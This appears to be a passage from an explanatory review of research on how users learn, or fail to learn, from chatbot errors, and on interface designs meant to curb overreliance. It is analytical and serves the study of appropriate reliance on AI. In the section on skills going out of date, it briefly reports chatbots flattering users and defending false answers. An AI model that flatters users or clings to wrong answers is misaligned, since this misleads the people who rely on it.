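Some students didn't notice errors. One said, "I probably don't register how often it is incorrect." Others suspected errors but carried on. When the moderator asked what they did with information they couldn't check, one student said, "Cross your fingers," and another said they would try to keep going.

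Errors that broke the program were obvious, but they didn't always make students rely on AI less. Several students had let AI write code they didn't understand, so when it failed, they could only try to fix it by asking AI again. One switched to a different AI model and got similar answers. Another switched and got a fix that worked, which presumably strengthened their reliance on AI. These students knew that AI made mistakes, and some complained bitterly about it, but this did little to change what they did because they had no alternative.

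One team did change course after its project "failed spectacularly" just before the first deadline. Until then, its members had accepted the AI's code without caring what was in it. After the failure, they spent three hours watching tutorials on their software framework and concluded that the AI couldn't handle it properly. They knew from the failure that something was wrong, but they needed the tutorials to see where the AI was weak. The teaching staff had also given a lecture on working with AI and relaxed the deadlines, which some students said gave them time to learn.

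The study shows how an error can lead to more reliance, but not how often it does, because the researchers didn't count how many students followed each path and left out teams with serious personal conflicts. Cassee and colleagues also cite a survey of 299 students in which those who trusted and routinely used AI reported thinking less deeply about their work, even if they had earlier experience with AI.

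### Four weeks with a chatbot that was nearly always right

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, has attracted attention as evidence that people become dependent on AI over time. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items without help. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

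The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their unaided accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fake items. If the decline reflects a real loss of skill, these users would also become worse at catching the chatbot's own false claims.

Rani and colleagues also compared what participants wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions. They classified 14 people (21%) as "Dependency Developers", who moved from judging for themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. Another 18 were sceptical at first but came to trust it, while only eight grew more critical. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes even as performance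 declined.

This is weak evidence about learning from errors, because the chatbot made hardly any. Before the study, the researchers tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Growing trust was a sensible response to a chatbot that was nearly always right. The study does show that a few weeks of good answers can win over sceptics, who may then be poorly prepared for a bad answer.

The decline in skill is uncertain too. No comparison group did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session might explain some of it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The categories are also rough, since the paper quotes one participant's remark as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

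### Customers of a company's chatbot

People may have even less chance to learn about the chatbots on airline, hospital and shop websites, because they use each one only occasionally. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on whether users of such systems notice false answers. They distinguish between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance.

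The review found few direct studies of real customers, so most of its evidence comes from related tasks such as AI-assisted search. All 18 studies it lists examine reliance, but only two examine scepticism. When people in these studies rely less on a chatbot, researchers usually infer that they became more sceptical without measuring it. We therefore don't know whether customers are sceptical of company chatbots to begin with, let alone whether errors make them more so.

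General scepticism about chatbots may not be enough to protect users from their errors. In one study in the review, Spearing and colleagues (2025) lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information, but particular false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before. A person can believe that chatbots often make things up and still accept the next false claim, because nothing marks it as false.

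### Applying the lesson to the wrong task

Someone who has seen a chatbot fail still has to work out where it will fail next. People normally judge this by how hard a task is. For example, a colleague who can't add up a restaurant bill probably can't prepare a tax return. This reasoning doesn't work for chatbots, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier".

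To test how people respond to an AI tool's errors, Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and its failures were on either the simplest ones or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

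The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because they would make the tool seem unpredictable. But people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the pattern of errors was easy to see in both groups. A real chatbot's errors are much less orderly.

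People also tend to assume that an AI will act as a person would. In an experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decisions. Their predictions were closer to what people typically chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment tested choices, not factual errors, but a similar habit could lead someone to expect human mistakes from a chatbot and overlook the ones it actually makes.

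Whatever a user learns may also go out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they had to use GPT-5, which behaved differently under similar instructions. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% of comparable conversations for GPT-4.5. When defending a false answer, GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 had done so in 4.6% of comparable ones. A user who had learned to treat flattery or backtracking as a warning sign would have found it much less useful after the change.

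A chatbot's politeness might also make users less likely to learn distrust from its errors. When a user points out a mistake, the chatbot may apologise and supply a better answer within seconds, so she may remember the exchange as helpful. This is a plausible guess, but the title of an experiment by Pak and colleagues, listed by Blanchard and colleagues, states the opposite effect: *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2025).

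### When distrust goes too far

Distrust goes too far when a user stops using a system that is more accurate than she is, for example after one embarrassing error.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested a similar situation before chatbots were so widely used. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated level of confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and expressed less confidence when it was wrong. For some participants, though, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but stated with high confidence.

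Those five errors had a lasting effect. In one comparison, people who had seen them bet 5.3 cents on average over the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents for those who had not. By then, the first group could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others (90% against 92%), but they were less willing to act on their judgement and so earned less. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets.

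When the AI made confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia, people lowered their bets on the other type too, by a little over half as much. Some of this distrust is reasonable, since a person can't know how far a fault extends, but it meant people also bet less on answers that were as reliable as before.

Trust may recover more quickly in everyday life. The whole session took about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses could weaken mistrust. A bet also reflects people's confidence in their own judgement as well as their trust in the AI. Still, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a similar reaction. Feedback generally raised trust in an accurate AI over time, but when people followed the AI and it did worse than they would have alone, they trusted it less on the next task and performed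 worse.

In both experiments, people learned the correct answer each time, which chatbot users rarely do. Users are therefore most likely to distrust a chatbot too much when its errors are obvious, such as after code crashes or a colleague points out a fake citation, but it is still better than the alternative.

People can also undervalue a good tool without any dramatic failure. In the diagram experiment, participants who had seen one, three and five errors in ten attempts bid 27, 24 and 21 cents for a chance to win 50 cents with the tool. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, ignoring the effort involved. Bids fell as errors rose, but by less than a third as much as the tool's value. Those who had seen the fewest errors undervalued the tool the most, although participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have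 expected worse results than they had seen.

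## Calibrated answers and interfaces that prompt checking

Users seldom find out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong, so developers could try to show them which ones are doubtful. This prevents harm only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the reply conveys that confidence, and the user acts on it. Suppose a chatbot puts a 60% probability on its answer about a drug dose, and 60% of answers given that probability are right. The user won't learn of the doubt if the reply only states the dose, and even if it opens with "I'm not sure", she may still take the drug because she has no other source to check.

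### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Researchers often measure how far it falls short with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap in the group)

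Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 |

Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. A chatbot that put 82% on every answer and got 82 out of 100 right would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help a user choose which answers to check. The chatbot in the table is less well calibrated, but its confidence is more helpful because 10 of its 18 errors are among the 20 answers with low confidence.

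Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random and 1 when the separation is perfect.

### What people infer from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) used both scores to compare models with the people reading their answers. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence. The researchers calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers or, for trivia questions, to the statement that its answer was true.

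When people read ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether the models' answers were correct had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations left out. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

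The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions that covered the models' levels of confidence roughly evenly, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Someone used to better answers would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the AUC depends only on how they ranked the answers.

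In a second set of experiments, the models gave explanations of different lengths, which said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence closely followed these words. People were also more confident when the explanations were longer, but long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence.

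Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the models' probabilities justify. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long and detailed ones. And once a model has produced an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports it.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" for a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing judgements, so the result still needs testing with a chatbot that adjusts its wording to its confidence as it answers.

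Wording that matched the model's confidence reduced overtrust, but it did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right on 39% of those questions.

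### Saying "I'm not sure"

Developers can easily make a chatbot express doubt, but it has to do so when its answers are more likely to be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models used phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure, but" with little relation to the accuracy of their answers.

Their own experiment tested how people respond to such phrases. In it, 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. For some participants, the engine hedged some of its answers in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"). For others, it used an impersonal phrase ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike.

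People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the engine, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw none. They seem to have improved by accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better, because one effect can reach statistical significance and a slightly smaller one miss it even when there is no real difference between them.

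Random hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong, so people must have improved for another reason. They may have checked the answers, since the engine included links to sources. That would also explain why accuracy rose here but not in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants could check answers only against their own knowledge.

The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question, depending on how it began:

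| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is 40 points, and a developer could easily have treated the two as equivalent.

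The table also shows that a strong hedge can lead people to reject correct answers. If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" whenever it is 60% confident, and 60% of those answers are right, people who ignore them will reject three right answers for every two wrong ones. That does little harm if they look up the answer instead. If they give up or guess, they may be worse off than if they had believed the chatbot.

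Stating confidence as a number would be less ambiguous, and Microsoft's design guidance gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of hedging. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with the people who will use the system.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot could also decline to answer when its confidence is low. If the chatbot with 100 answers withheld the 20 doubtful ones, users would avoid 10 errors but lose 10 right answers. Of the remaining 80 answers, 90% would be right, compared with 82% of the full set.

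Users might trust such a chatbot's remaining answers more. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice from an AI after every initial choice. The other group twice saw "No advice available" instead, and had read that the AI would give recommendations when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

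The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the most confident, roughly the top quarter of the sample, 53.3% switched when the AI had sometimes declined to give advice, compared with 38.2% when it had always given it. Among the others, switching fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The AI's declining to give advice seems to have kept the confident group from losing interest. When their initial choices were poor, people who always received advice became less willing to follow it as the session went on, while those who had seen the AI decline did not. The paper attributes this to reduced mental effort, but estimates that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the effect.

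The experiment can't show whether declining to give advice reduces overreliance, because all the advice was sound and the AI withheld it at random. Being more willing to follow it could do no harm. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, that willingness would have led the confident group to accept more of its errors.

### Making people think first

A designer can leave the AI's answer as it is and change when people see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. In one, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

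The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. The table compares the average for the three forcing designs with two ordinary designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately:

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
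|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think prevented many errors on the pictures the AI got wrong, although they still did much worse on these than people without AI. Their overall score hardly changed, because they rejected more wrong suggestions but also made less use of right ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%.

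If people's behaviour stayed the same, forcing would raise the overall score only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate AI, forcing would be worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than ignoring a right one. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their results don't show that answering first is the best.

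The benefit of forcing also depended partly on the user. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% correct on the complete task, which included choosing a replacement. Those who enjoy it less went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved substantially at picking the right ingredient to replace.

### Three changes tested together

Bo and colleagues compared three changes to GPT-4o's answers in their experiment with law school admission questions and jars of beans:

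- A disclaimer at the end of every answer reminded people to verify it.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An answer with its conclusion removed left people to work out what the chatbot was recommending.

On the law school questions, they had these effects:

| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
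| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Conclusion removed | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often. Removing the conclusion and highlighting also seem to have made them follow right advice less often, though those drops could be chance. Only the disclaimer statistically significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (*p* = 0.04). The study compared three changes on several measures, so one result of that size could easily arise by chance. None of the changes improved this ratio when people estimated the number of beans, and none detectably raised the share of law school questions they got right.

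Highlighting may have failed because the probability a model gives a word isn't the probability that the word is correct. A model can split its probability between "roughly" and "about" but give a high probability to the fact that follows. Colouring doubtful numbers worked much better in the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where the colours closely matched the errors.

The disclaimer's success is also hard to reconcile with Blanchard and colleagues' conclusion that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They describe a study in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice.

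### Evidence beside the answer

People can act on doubt only if they have something to check the answer against. Links to sources helped people reject wrong answers from the fictional model Theta, whereas explanations made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping people evaluate it.

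Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that her rent is too high. It could explain that it considered the postcode and the floor area, which describes its method but gives her nothing to test. Or it could list three similar flats nearby with their rents and links to the advertisements. If she finds that one of the flats is half the size of hers, she has a reason to doubt the answer.

Evidence helps only if people look at it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a button for checking false health claims lowered trust only among those who clicked it.

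Descriptions of where a system tends to fail could help people decide which answers to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions improved reliance across three kinds of task. For example, an accountant warned that a chatbot often gets recent tax changes wrong would know when to open the official guidance. The evidence for this approach is still limited, and developers would have to update the descriptions for each new model.

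### A better score without better judgement

Showing people more information can raise their scores without helping them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments based on the car's photographs and specifications, with explanations for all three. The share of correct decisions, which the paper uses as its measure of appropriate reliance, was 61.8% with the verdict alone and 66.9% with the additions.

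| | Verdict only | With all the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the fuller display, people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their scores rose because it was right about 75% of the cars. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would have lowered their scores.

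The separate assessments had their effect on cars where the two agreed. When people saw this agreement, they rejected 25.0% of wrong verdicts instead of 37.5%. Yet the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants were right not to treat conflict as a warning here, since it did not predict errors. In a real system conflict might predict errors, and we can't tell from this experiment whether people would then learn to use it.

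### Why products may avoid friction

Each of these measures has drawbacks for users. Bo and colleagues' participants rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three changes. When the chatbot left out its final number of beans, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first guess. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But the forcing designs scored only slightly lower on whether people wanted to use them (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance. Users may therefore tolerate a modest amount of extra effort.

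Warnings can also lose their effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer on only four questions, in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it over time, as they do with repeated false alarms. When the same notice appears under every answer, it doesn't help people decide which ones to check, so they soon have good reason to ignore it.

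Companies that sell chatbots have reasons to leave such measures out. A company that chose the design users found most helpful would pick the ordinary answer over any of Bo and colleagues' three changes, much as it would pick flattery if it went by ratings. A chatbot that hedges or declines may also look less capable than a rival that always answers.

Legal liability may have the opposite effect. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, a tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling gives companies a reason to prevent errors from reaching customers, but only errors that a customer notices and has the means to pursue.

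### Where checking pays

As in Lijo's model of a worker who checks AI drafts, a check is worthwhile only if it is likely to save more time than it takes. Designers can therefore help by making checks quicker or by showing people where errors are likely.

To compare the two, take the chatbot with 18 errors in 100 answers, 10 of them among the 20 with low confidence. Suppose each uncaught error costs the user 40 minutes:

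| What the user checks | Time spent checking | Errors missed | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 18 | 720 min | 720 min |
| 20 answers at random, 5 minutes each | 100 min | 14.4 | 576 min | 676 min |
| The 20 doubtful answers, 5 minutes each | 100 min | 8 | 320 min | 420 min |
| All 100 answers, 5 minutes each | 500 min | 0 | 0 min | 500 min |
| All 100 answers, 2 minutes each | 200 min | 0 | 0 min | 200 min |

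A general warning at best leads people to check some answers at random, which saves 44 minutes. Marking the doubtful answers saves 300 minutes for the same amount of checking. Cutting the time per check to two minutes, perhaps by linking each claim to the passage that supports it, saves even more in this example because it makes every answer worth checking. If an error wasted only 15 minutes, the confident answers would not be worth checking even at two minutes each, and users would again need to know which answers to doubt.

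Marking doubtful answers may lead people to assume that unmarked answers are safe, a risk the table leaves out. The chatbot gave eight wrong answers with high confidence, and these would go unmarked. In the used-car experiment, people checked less critically when they saw a reassuring signal that meant nothing, which suggests the danger is real. Designers could reduce it by showing doubt without adding any badge of approval, and by planting errors in unmarked answers during testing to see whether users still catch them.

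Marks could be especially useful to people whose employers give them too little time. The benefits reviewer, who has time to check only 40 of her 200 drafts properly, catches two of the day's ten errors on average if she picks drafts at random. If the system's confidence were good enough to place six errors among the 40 most doubtful drafts, she could catch those six in the same shift. The other four applicants would still receive a wrong decision, because she would have no time to check the other 160 drafts.
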